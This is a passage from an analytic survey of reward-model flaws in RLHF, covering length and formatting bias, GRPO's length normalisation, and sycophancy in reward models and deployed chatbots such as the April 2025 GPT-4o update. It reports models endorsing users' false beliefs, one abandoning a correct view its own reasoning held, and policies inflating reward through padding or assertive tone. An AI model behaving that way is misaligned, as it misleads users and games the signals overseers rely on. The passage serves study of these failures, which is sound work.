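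| Length as the only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length only, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 untrained answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward that measured only length did about as well as one learned from thousands of comparisons. The judges may have favoured length themselves, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, but they can't have judged by length alone. On WebGPT they preferred the 118-token answers to the 141-token ones, relative to the same baseline. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty partly explains why the length-only reward did well. Padding and repetition are unlikely under the base policy, so a policy that has to stay close to it while writing more may become more descriptive.

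This result could mean that the learned rewards had picked up little besides length, or that length was a fair guide to quality on these prompts, where the answers began at 59 or 100 tokens and had room to improve. The reward models give some support to the first reading. In the preference data, the longer answer won only 56 percent of comparisons on WebGPT, 60 percent on Stack and 63 percent on RLCD. Yet among answers to the same prompt, the learned rewards correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. The reward models had low confidence on most training pairs, and where their confidence was high they mostly favoured the longer answer, even when it was the wrong choice. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 percent to 52.6 percent, barely better than guessing.

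These were small models trained on 2023 data, and the correlation seems to have shrunk since. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, scored 64 answers to each of several hundred prompts with five reward models, four of them recent. The correlation between reward and length within a prompt averaged 0.10 in absolute value. The prompts and the models that wrote the answers were different, so the two sets of figures are only roughly comparable.

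### Lists, bold type and emojis

Formatting is easier to test than length, because one can usually strip it out and leave the words alone. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took responses that contained a given pattern, removed the pattern, and asked various preference models to choose between the two versions. They used 200 pairs for each pattern. These are the percentages of pairs in which four of the models chose the decorated version, with ties split evenly:

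| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as judge | 90 | 76 | 87 | 81 | 87 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 51 | 55 | 35 | 27 |
| FsfairX | 96 | 69 | 15 | 29 | 65 |
| OffsetBias | 78 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 |

All four preferred bold type but agreed little on the rest. FsfairX rejected the version with emojis 85 percent of the time. If emojis are irrelevant, this is as much contamination as GPT-4's preference for them. It corresponds to Messick's irrelevant difficulty, where something irrelevant lowers a score.

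A small amount of data can create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues removed every response containing a list from a set of comparisons and trained a reward model on the rest. The model chose the list version of a response 51 percent of the time. When they added pairs in which the list version won, making up 0.7 percent of the data, the figure rose to 77.5 percent. Policies trained against such rewards used more of the favoured formatting, an example of the amplification discussed later.

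Zhang and colleagues treat 50 percent as the mark of an unbiased model. That is reasonable for emojis, which GPT-4 favoured in their data and people did not. It is less obviously right for lists and bold type, which people also favoured. A numbered list can make instructions easier to follow, so removing the numbers may make the response worse even though the words stay the same.

### Changing one feature and asking people

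A better standard is how people judge the same pairs. This requires pairs that differ in only one feature, and for most features, deleting symbols does not produce such pairs.

A simple way to estimate a feature's effect on reward is the reward gap, the mean reward of responses that have the feature minus the mean reward of those that lack it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) point out in *RATE* that this gap also includes the effects of whatever accompanies the feature. If the negative film reviews in a data set also have more typos, a reward model that penalizes only typos will seem to penalize negative reviews. The researchers therefore have a language model rewrite each response, asking it to change only the feature. But the model also makes other changes, such as correcting typos. So they have it rewrite the result to restore the original feature, then compare the two rewrites.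 The typos are corrected in both, so the correction cancels out.

This works if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and simply add to the reward. That seems plausible for sentiment but doubtful for length, because a model tends to add information when asked to lengthen a text and remove it when asked to shorten one. The second rewrite does not cancel that difference.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the double-rewrite method to test four reward models on five features, with 100 questions for each. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1 percent of the time, and people preferred it 33.7 percent of the time. About 90 pairs had a clear majority, so the human figure could be off by ten points in either direction, but the gap is 26.4 points.

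Their example of a lengthened answer shows that rewriting an answer to make it longer can also add content. The short version states that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds that the exercise might be jogging or cycling, for at least 30 minutes a day, and mentions cortisol, though most of the added words are padding. If the extra content had any value, people's preference for the shorter version is even more striking.

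The other features show how misleading the 50 percent standard can be. The reward models chose the version with more structure, typically a list, 89.5 percent of the time. That is a severe bias by Zhang's standard, but people chose the more structured version about as often. The reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5 percent of the time, which looks nearly neutral by the same standard, but people chose it only 20.9 percent of the time.

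If the readers' verdicts stand for the target, lists, jargon and length get different labels. Lists are relevant, and the reward gives them roughly the right weight. Jargon is a case of deficiency, because readers dislike it and the reward gives it almost no weight. Readers also disliked padding, but the reward models favored it, so on a strict reading the reward is distorted, with a weight of the wrong sign. It is contaminated only for designers who are indifferent to padding. In practice most people would call it contamination whether the designers dislike padding or are indifferent to it, and the remedy either way is to stop rewarding padding.

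Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined the training data shared by all four reward models. When only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators chose the one with jargon 54.4 percent of the time. Yet people rejected jargon when it was the only difference between responses. A likely explanation is that technical language accompanies expertise in ordinary responses. The reward models were trained on this correlation without any comparisons that separated jargon from what the annotators valued, which is a real example of the omitted-variable problem from the previous section.

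### Equal content, different length

Mathematics problems allow a cleaner test, because one can check that a longer solution is still correct. Fein and colleagues generated three solutions to each of a set of grade-school problems: a correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length (184), and a wordier rewrite of the correct one (477). They measured how often each reward model preferred the correct solution to the incorrect one, and whether this changed when the wordy rewrite replaced the original correct solution. Their standard allowed the reward to depend on length, as long as wordiness made no difference when correctness was fixed.

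All five reward models failed, though not in the same direction. An older one built on the language model DeBERTa could not tell correct from incorrect solutions of ordinary length, but preferred the correct solution at a high rate once it was padded. Several newer ones penalized the padding, sometimes enough to prefer a concise wrong answer to a wordy right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have gone too far. (Later sections take up length penalties and other corrections.)

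One of these newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, still tended to give higher rewards to longer responses on a general test set, with a correlation of 0.27. Its reward rose with length across ordinary responses but fell with length when the answer stayed the same. The two results come from different kinds of prompt, but a little algebra shows how both can be true of the same model.

Let $d$ be the useful detail in a response and $\ell$ its length, both standardized, and suppose they have a correlation of 0.5. Suppose the reward is

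$$R = 0.6\,d + 0.2\,\ell.$$

A response that is one standard deviation longer than average has, on average, half a standard deviation more detail, so its expected reward is higher by $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.5$. Of this increase, 0.3 is a valid reward for detail and 0.2 is a reward for length itself. If the weight on length were $-0.1$ instead of 0.2, the reward model would penalize padding, but the longer response's expected reward would still be higher by 0.2.

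To isolate the reward for length, one has to compare responses with the same detail and different lengths. Singhal and colleagues instead used bins to compare responses of the same length. This removes the 0.2 but also the 0.3, so the 2 percent on WebGPT does not mean that 98 percent of the gain was contamination. Some of the gain may have come from rewarding more detailed answers.

Matching lengths is still useful for checking whether a result depends on length. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) does this by regression. In one of its tests, on utilitarian judgements, every reward model tended to prefer the longer candidate, and ten extra tokens multiplied the odds of a candidate being preferred by between two and four. Yet the estimated accuracy at equal length was within 0.03 of the raw accuracy. Reward models also make errors when lengths are nearly equal. In Liu,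 Bo and colleagues' *HARVE* (2026), lawyers and a language model wrote pairs of answers to legal and policy questions in which the flawed answer had, on average, 1.01 times as many words as the sound one. Where the flaw was an appeal to fake or unsupported authority, two of eight reward models each failed to prefer the sound answer in more than 40 percent of pairs.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that most of the apparent preference for length is a preference for information. With GPT-4 as the judge, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But GPT-4 chose a single copy of an answer over the same answer pasted three times in a row, which a judge that favored only length would not have done. It also chose the single copy over answers padded with broad, unrelated remarks.

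This rules out the crudest kind of contamination, at least for GPT-4. A subtler kind remains possible, because fluent padding, unlike text repeated three times, is not obviously defective. The reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* often rewarded fluent padding. Hu and colleagues also measure information by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt, so even an irrelevant fact counts as information.

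Open-ended questions have no answer key, so somebody has to decide what counts as the same content. Lamparth and colleagues note that existing corrections mostly treat length as a single feature, to be kept or removed whole. Dividing it into a valid and an invalid part requires not only preference data but also controlled changes to the text, trusted labels of quality, or an assumption that the relationships will stay the same on new responses. *CoLD* (2025), which deals with models that score the steps of a mathematical solution, uses an assumed causal diagram to estimate the effect of length with correctness held constant, then subtracts that effect from the score.

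### A feature that stops being relevant

So far the weight on length has been a single number, but the value of more words depends on how long the answer already is. Suppose a question needs 400 words to answer fully. Each hundred words up to that point adds 1 unit of value, and further words add nothing. Every hundred words, useful or not, also subtracts 0.1 for the burden on the reader. The reward rises by 0.5 per hundred words at any length. Going from 200 to 300 words then raises the value by 0.9 but the reward by only 0.5, so the reward gives length too little weight. Going from 2,000 to 2,100 words lowers the value by 0.1 but still raises the reward by 0.5.

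The reward is the same in both cases, but length is relevant at 200 words, where it reflects detail the reader wants, and irrelevant or slightly harmful at 2,000. A reward model trained mostly on short answers could learn the 0.5 correctly and then apply it to answers far longer than any the raters saw.

The experiment with length as the only reward fits the idea that the first extra tokens helped more than the later ones. On RLCD, answers averaging 98 tokens won 64 percent of comparisons, and answers averaging 163 tokens won 51 percent. This is weak evidence about length, because the longer answers came from training without the KL penalty and may have been worse in other ways.

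Whether length bias counts as contamination depends, as before, on which other features are on the list. If detail is on the list, any positive weight on length would be contamination, whether the response has 200 words or 2,000. This description is simpler, and it matches the comparison of responses with equal content. But only someone who can measure detail can use it, and a developer who could do that would probably include detail in the reward.

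### When the reward is not at fault

A policy's answers can also grow longer for reasons unrelated to what the reward measures. The clearest case is reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an influential early one, was trained with rewards for accuracy and for following a set format. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts that its answers got longer and its performance improved as training went on. Many people took the extra length as a sign that the model was learning to reason more thoroughly.

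Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found another cause in the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, GRPO draws a group of $G$ responses and compares their rewards. Leaving out a term that limits the size of each update, it maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\rho_{i,t}\,A_i, \qquad A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}.$$

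Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of its token $t$ under the policy being updated, divided by that token's probability under the policy that generated the response. The advantage $A_i$ is positive if the response did better than the group's average and negative if it did worse. The problem is the factor $1/|o_i|$, which divides the advantage by the response's length.

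In a group of four responses, two correct with a reward of 1 and two wrong with a reward of 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct responses have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones an advantage of −1. Dividing the advantage by response length gives each token −0.01 in a wrong response of 100 tokens, but only −0.001 in one of 1,000 tokens. Training therefore makes the short wrong response less likely much faster than the long one, and over many updates the policy's wrong answers tend to get longer. Among correct answers, training favors the short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger share of the positive advantage.

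Liu and colleagues removed the factor, along with the division by the standard deviation, which gives some questions more influence than others. They trained a small model with and without these changes, using the same reward of 1 or 0. Length rose along with the reward in both runs, so some of the growth probably reflected useful reasoning. But under the original formula, answers kept getting longer after the improvement in reward slowed. The corrected formula largely stopped this and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter, with no loss of accuracy.

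The reward in this experiment gives length a weight of exactly zero, so it would pass a test for length bias that compared a short and a long solution with the same answer. The reward is deficient, since the designers presumably prefer a short solution to a long one and the reward omits this. That helps explain why nothing held the length back, but to explain why the length grew, and why it grew mostly in wrong answers, one has to look at the loss.

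Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, even though PPO's formula does not include it. One of the five was trl, the library Singhal and colleagues had used in 2023, so the loss may have contributed to the growth in length they recorded. It was probably not the main cause, because their reward models' correlation with length does not depend on the training code. Also, when they balanced the Stack comparisons by length and trained a policy on the resulting reward, its answers averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before training.

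## Is sycophancy contamination, deficiency or both?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. In one of their test prompts, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." A response that agrees with the user is sycophantic. The same answer to a user who has offered no opinion would be a factual error but not sycophancy under this definition.

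Many writers also use "sycophancy" for flattery, emotional validation and reluctance to criticize. These often accompany agreement, but a response can be warm and still correct the user. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed GPT-5.4-mini to act as a mildly sycophantic assistant and as an extremely sycophantic one. In tests about social situations, both versions validated the user in 94 percent of responses, so a measure of warmth would not have distinguished them. But when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer to a factual question, the mild version still ended with the right answer 45 percent of the time, and the extreme version only 9 percent.

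### Two explanations for one preference

A reward model that scores the mistaken answer about muscle above the correction may be rewarding agreement with the user. That would be contamination, because agreement adds nothing to a factual answer once its truth is settled. Or the model may fail to detect that the answer is false, which would be deficiency.

Let $a$ be 1 if a response endorses the user's belief and 0 if it contradicts it, and let $t$ be 1 if the response is true and 0 if it is false. In the simplest case the reward is

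$$R = \alpha a + \tau t.$$

If the user is wrong, endorsing the belief earns $\alpha$ and correcting it earns $\tau$. If the user is right, endorsing the belief earns both and contradicting it earns neither. The reward gaps in favour of agreement are therefore

$$G_{\text{wrong}} = \alpha - \tau, \qquad G_{\text{right}} = \alpha + \tau.$$

A gap of 0.2 when the user is wrong could come from $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\tau = 0.1$, or from $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\tau = 0.5$. The first reward gives truth very little weight, while the second gives it substantial weight but gives agreement even more. Prompts where the user is right distinguish the two, because the gaps are then 0.4 and 1.2. Removing the user's opinion also distinguishes them, because the gap is then just $\tau$.

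If the reward ignores both truth and agreement, the gap is zero. Deficiency alone therefore doesn't train a policy to agree more. It only fails to reduce the agreement already present in the base policy, much as a reward with no weight on length did not stop wrong answers from growing longer. The gap on false beliefs is positive only if the reward favors agreement or something that tends to come with it, such as a friendlier tone.

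### What raters preferred

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tried to separate agreement from truth in human preferences. They had found that five AI assistants of the time often deferred to users, and one, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions when asked whether it was sure. To see whether raters had encouraged this, they took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and how well a response matched the user's beliefs. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature raised the chance that a rater chose a response, holding the others constant.

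Truthfulness and matching the user's beliefs both raised the probability that a response was chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. The regression correctly predicted 71.3 percent of choices in held-out data, nearly as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

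Taken at face value, these estimates make both $\alpha$ and $\tau$ positive, which points to contamination. But the feature for agreement combined the user's beliefs with the user's preferences, and a response that respects someone's preference for vegetarian recipes is a better response. GPT-4's labels for truthfulness are also imperfect, so if users are usually right, agreement provides further evidence of truth and will get a positive weight even if the raters care only about truth. The scorer with a noisy measure of accuracy gave weight to length for the same reason.

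It helps to separate the cases where agreement is appropriate from those where it isn't. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, did this for three data sets, using a language model to grade the validity of each user's claim and how far each response agreed with it. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more, minus the percentage in which it agreed less:

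| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement is strong for valid claims and weak for invalid ones, as one would expect if the raters mostly rewarded agreement for being correct. However, the claims in this comparison also differ in type, since the valid ones are factual and the invalid ones moral. In Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on pairs of chatbot responses, the preference is strongest for invalid moral claims. That looks like contamination if one accepts the grader's view of which moral claims are invalid. Community Alignment, the data set from five countries, shows hardly any preference for agreement.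 A general human liking for agreement would not produce such different results across the data sets.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that raters can reward agreement for good reasons and still train a reward model to favour agreement in general. For example, suppose a reward model's own evidence favours the correction by three to one, and users who make this sort of claim are right 80 percent of the time, or four to one. If the two are independent, the combined odds are four to three in the user's favour. A reward model that scored only truth would then score agreement higher. This is the best available guess across all users, but every user who is wrong gets a sycophantic answer.

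### Testing reward models directly

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2, on 266 common misconceptions. For each, they generated 4,096 sycophantic answers and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. The Claude 2 reward model scored this answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained why the user was wrong above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 percent of the time. The two kinds of correction are equally true and disagree with the user equally, so a large part of the 95 percent reflects persuasive writing rather than agreement.

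Crowdworkers also compared the sycophantic answers with the explained corrections. They weren't the people who held the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This part of the problem is deficiency, since raters who cannot tell which answer is true cannot pass that information on to a reward model.

However, the reward model had more information about truth than its scores reflected. When Sharma and colleagues added an opening exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers, best-of-N selection with the same reward model produced less sycophancy. The request must have changed how much weight the model gave to what it could already detect, since it could not have given the model any new facts about the misconceptions.

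Selection against the ordinary version reduced some kinds of sycophancy, while other kinds increased during reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, and Sharma and colleagues argue that training would have removed it if the reward had strongly discouraged it. One would expect sycophancy to persist under a deficient reward, whether or not that reward also favoured agreement.

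Fein and colleagues ran a test with the control that the algebra calls for. They kept only questions on which a reward model gave its highest score to the correct answer when the user had expressed no opinion. They then added a suggestion from the user, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and recorded how often the reward model agreed with it:

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong user | Agrees with a right user | Difference |
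|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 41.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 40.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 58.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 72.2 |

AllenAI-Llama-8B is the clearest case of contamination. It identified all of these answers without a suggestion and almost never lost one when the user was right, but it favored the user's answer in more than half of the cases where the user was wrong. DeBERTa is harder to classify because it lost 40 percent of its correct answers even after a correct suggestion. Its rankings seem to be fragile, and this may account for some of its apparent agreement with wrong users. The other three models are in between. The last column shows that correctness still has a considerable effect on the four newer models' rankings after the user suggests an answer.

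Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the direction that encodes agreement from the reward models' internal representations. They could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other harm. This suggests that these models use agreement partly as a sign of correctness.

### When most raters favour agreement

One might expect that if raters usually choose the agreeing answer, a reward model trained on their choices will score agreement higher on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that this doesn't follow. For a given prompt they consider only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. With the Bradley-Terry model, their bias statistic is the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer:

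$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0)}\right].$$

Here $y_1$ is a random agreeing answer from the base policy and $y_0$ is a random correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly and the data is unlimited, each log-odds equals the difference in reward between the two answers. The average of these log-odds, $B(x)$, then equals the reward gap for agreement.

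Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat every correction 60 percent of the time. The remaining tenth also recommend something dangerous and win only 1 percent of the time. Agreement wins 54 percent of all comparisons, and in nine pairs out of ten most raters favour it. The log-odds are 0.41 for the ordinary answers and −4.60 for the dangerous ones, so

$$B = 0.9 \times 0.41 + 0.1 \times (-4.60) \approx -0.09.$$

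On average the learned reward is slightly lower for agreement. Wins of 60 percent need only a small difference in reward, but a loss of 99 to 1 needs a very large one. The margins in the table of preference data are counts of wins, so they do not settle which way a reward model trained on those data would lean. (The mean gap predicts the effect of weak optimization. Strong optimization depends on the highest-scoring answers, which in this example are the ordinary agreeing ones.)

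If no set of rewards can reproduce the raters' choices, even the sign of $B$ can mislead. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which $B$ is 0.316 but the reward gap is −0.066. They also show how large $B$ has to be for its sign to be safe. If all the preference probabilities on mixed pairs, real and predicted, lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and the reward model's predictions are off by $\varepsilon$ on average, the gap is at least

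$$B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

With probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and an average error of two percentage points, any $B$ above 0.22 guarantees a positive gap.

### How often does agreement get the higher reward?

To measure the gap in practice, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt they generated 128 answers, instructing the model to support the user's stance in 64 and to put accuracy first in the other 64. They scored the answers with public reward models and compared the two averages. The answers meant to support the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, and this share was similar for three reward models of quite different sizes.

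These reward models therefore favoured the correction on most prompts. There are enough exceptions to matter, but they do not show that agreement caused the higher reward. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction to support the user may also have produced a more encouraging style, and they did not control for length or sentiment. A few prompts also contain no false belief to correct. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

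The comparison also needs the control that Fein and colleagues used. A reward model that picks the wrong answer to 35 percent of these questions when the user has no opinion would give much the same result even with $\alpha = 0$. Such errors are likely because many of the questions come from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The 30 to 40 percent figure is a good estimate of how often these rewards favoured a false answer over a correction, but it mixes contamination with deficiency in unknown proportions.

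Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. Raters may find it more supportive or polite, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they may hold the same false belief and choose the answer they think is true. The researchers conjecture, but did not test, that the second effect is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, and that reward models trained on such ratings will be more sycophantic than those trained on independent people's ratings.

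The large margin in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, fits the conjecture, but the three data sets also differ in their topics, instructions and raters. Naveed and Fain had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model and then rate it. People rated the version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement about 0.8 points lower on respect, on a five-point scale, than the ordinary version, which had no special instructions. They also trusted it less and were less satisfied with it. The extremely sycophantic version did no better than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users often. These users were rating their own conversations, but the questions had no correct answers, and the experiment did not separate disagreement from a colder tone.

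The two reasons for favouring agreement would call for different labels, though both can leave the reward model with the same positive $\alpha$. A rater who rewards politeness over truth adds an irrelevant influence to the data, while one who shares the user's mistake is trying to reward truth but lacks the knowledge to do it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday the 27th to limit the damage and started restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback for responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous."

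OpenAI's fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes adding a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." The company called this an early assessment and published neither the reward weights nor an experiment that isolated the new signal.

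An invented example shows how a new signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives unwarranted agreement a weight of −0.2 and the thumbs signal gives it +0.6. If the thumbs signal makes up a share $\lambda$ of the total reward, the combined weight is

$$-0.2(1-\lambda) + 0.6\lambda = -0.2 + 0.8\lambda.$$

The reward discourages unwarranted agreement as long as $\lambda$ is below a quarter and encourages it above that, though neither signal has changed.

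If the elements of the criterion are signals, this sycophancy is distortion, because OpenAI wanted responses to be both liked by users and correct, and it got the proportions wrong. If the elements are features of the responses, the reward favoured unwarranted agreement, which OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged. Strictly, that is also distortion, because the feature has a weight of the wrong sign, but as with padding, most people would call it contamination. The second description is more useful for finding the fault, since it identifies the behaviour that the thumbs signal rewarded, but the first better explains why the fault appeared when it did.

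The checks before release were also flawed. OpenAI's standard tests gave generally good results, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy, so the company's criterion for releasing a model was deficient. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they were open to the same influence as the new reward, rather like a supervisor's ratings that reflect the test they are supposed to validate. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial had liked it, and later called that the wrong decision.

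### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Short tests now find very little sycophancy of the narrow kind. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports rates at or near zero for three recent models on brief prompts with false premises or a single objection from the user. Longer conversations are another matter. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user who made a new argument at every turn. They counted a collapse when the tested model asserted the false belief as its own, unconditional view. These are the percentages of 100 false beliefs on which each model had collapsed:

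| Model | After 5 turns | After 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 |

Lack of knowledge explains few of these collapses, since the models initially gave the correct position on 92 to 98 of the 100 questions. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, they found the correct position still there in 50 to 89 percent of the collapses they analysed. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. Its reasoning identified this as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out.

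A policy that reaches the right answer in its reasoning but gives the wrong one has probably learned that agreement is rewarded, which favours contamination. But the reasoning shows only what the policy could work out, and the reward that trained it may have been less accurate than the policy at separating true answers from false ones. Some sycophancy also depends on the prompt. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user directly before the question, unwarranted agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average. The reward hadn't changed, although earlier training may have made the models sensitive to such profiles.

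Not every reward now comes from human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because judges applying them tended to favour sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony gave credit to responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong," so the contamination is visible in the text of the criterion. They trained a small model on each rubric and on its opposite. Unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9 percent with the rubrics and 36.9 percent with their opposites. This effect is modest, and randomly chosen values gave mixed results.

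### Contamination, with deficiency as one of its causes

Sycophancy is best classified as contamination of the reward by agreement, often made worse by poor measurement of truth. Deficiency alone cannot explain why a reward would be higher for agreeing with a false belief than for correcting it. The rewards also partly track truth. Raters rewarded it in the regression, and most of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested agreed with right users far more often than with wrong ones. These models could pick out the correct answer until the user suggested another. Deficiency still matters, because a reward that measured truth better would depend less on agreement as a sign of truth and would penalize false answers more heavily.

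The best argument against classifying sycophancy as contamination is that agreement with the user is evidence that an answer is correct. Users are often right and a reward model's judgments are always uncertain, so a user's suggestion should affect its score. Even when the model ranks the correct answer first, a narrow margin can reflect considerable uncertainty. On this view, the underlying fault is that the reward model measures truth poorly, and sycophancy is a symptom of that. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) provides some support. It found that language models also move toward claims from sources other than the user, and move further when the source seems more reliable. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, the models followed the outside source more often, which is hard to explain as a tendency to please the user.

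If this is right, the fault is closer to distortion, because the model gives too much weight to a legitimate piece of evidence. It would still be a fault in AllenAI-Llama-8B, which abandoned more than half of its correct answers because of what a user said. But the argument does not easily explain the thumbs signal in GPT-4o, or a rubric that gives credit for leaving factual errors uncorrected. For reward models in general, one could repeat Fein and colleagues' test, attributing the same wrong answer to the user in some prompts and to a stranger in others. A reward contaminated by agreement should change mainly when the answer is attributed to the user, whereas one that treats the answer as evidence should change in both cases.

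## What do rewards leave out?

Poor measurement of truth helps make rewards sycophantic, but it also does harm when the user has expressed no opinion. A reward can miss a quality because raters could not check it, the scoring rule omits it, or an automatic test does not cover it.

### Errors that raters don't notice

A reward can barely penalize factual errors, even when raters care a great deal about them, if the raters miss most of them. Suppose a rater takes off one point for each factual error they notice, but notices only three in ten. Each factual error then lowers the rating by 0.3 points on average. If the same rater takes off half a point for each spelling mistake and notices every one, each spelling mistake lowers the rating by 0.5 points. A reward model fitted to these ratings would penalize spelling mistakes more than factual errors.

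Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found signs that overall ratings underweight factual errors. They studied ratings of 900 texts, mostly news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from language models. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, and a separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of material in the prompt lowered it much less.

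Perhaps the raters cared little about facts, or perhaps they didn't check them. Noise in the error labels may also explain part of the low weight, because noise in a label pushes its estimated weight towards zero. These labels came from crowdworkers too, whose agreement was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

A further experiment suggests that failure to notice errors is a large part of the problem. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, and annotated a sample of the texts themselves as a more careful standard. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the text was assertive. In cautious texts they reported more factual errors than in ordinary ones, though the researchers found fewer. (Cautious texts tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong.)

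The penalty for an error depends on the model's tone, so a policy can raise its reward by sounding more certain without becoming more accurate. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall score, though this may be partly because good texts sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, wrote more assertively than other models with the same quality ratings. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in many ways besides preference training.

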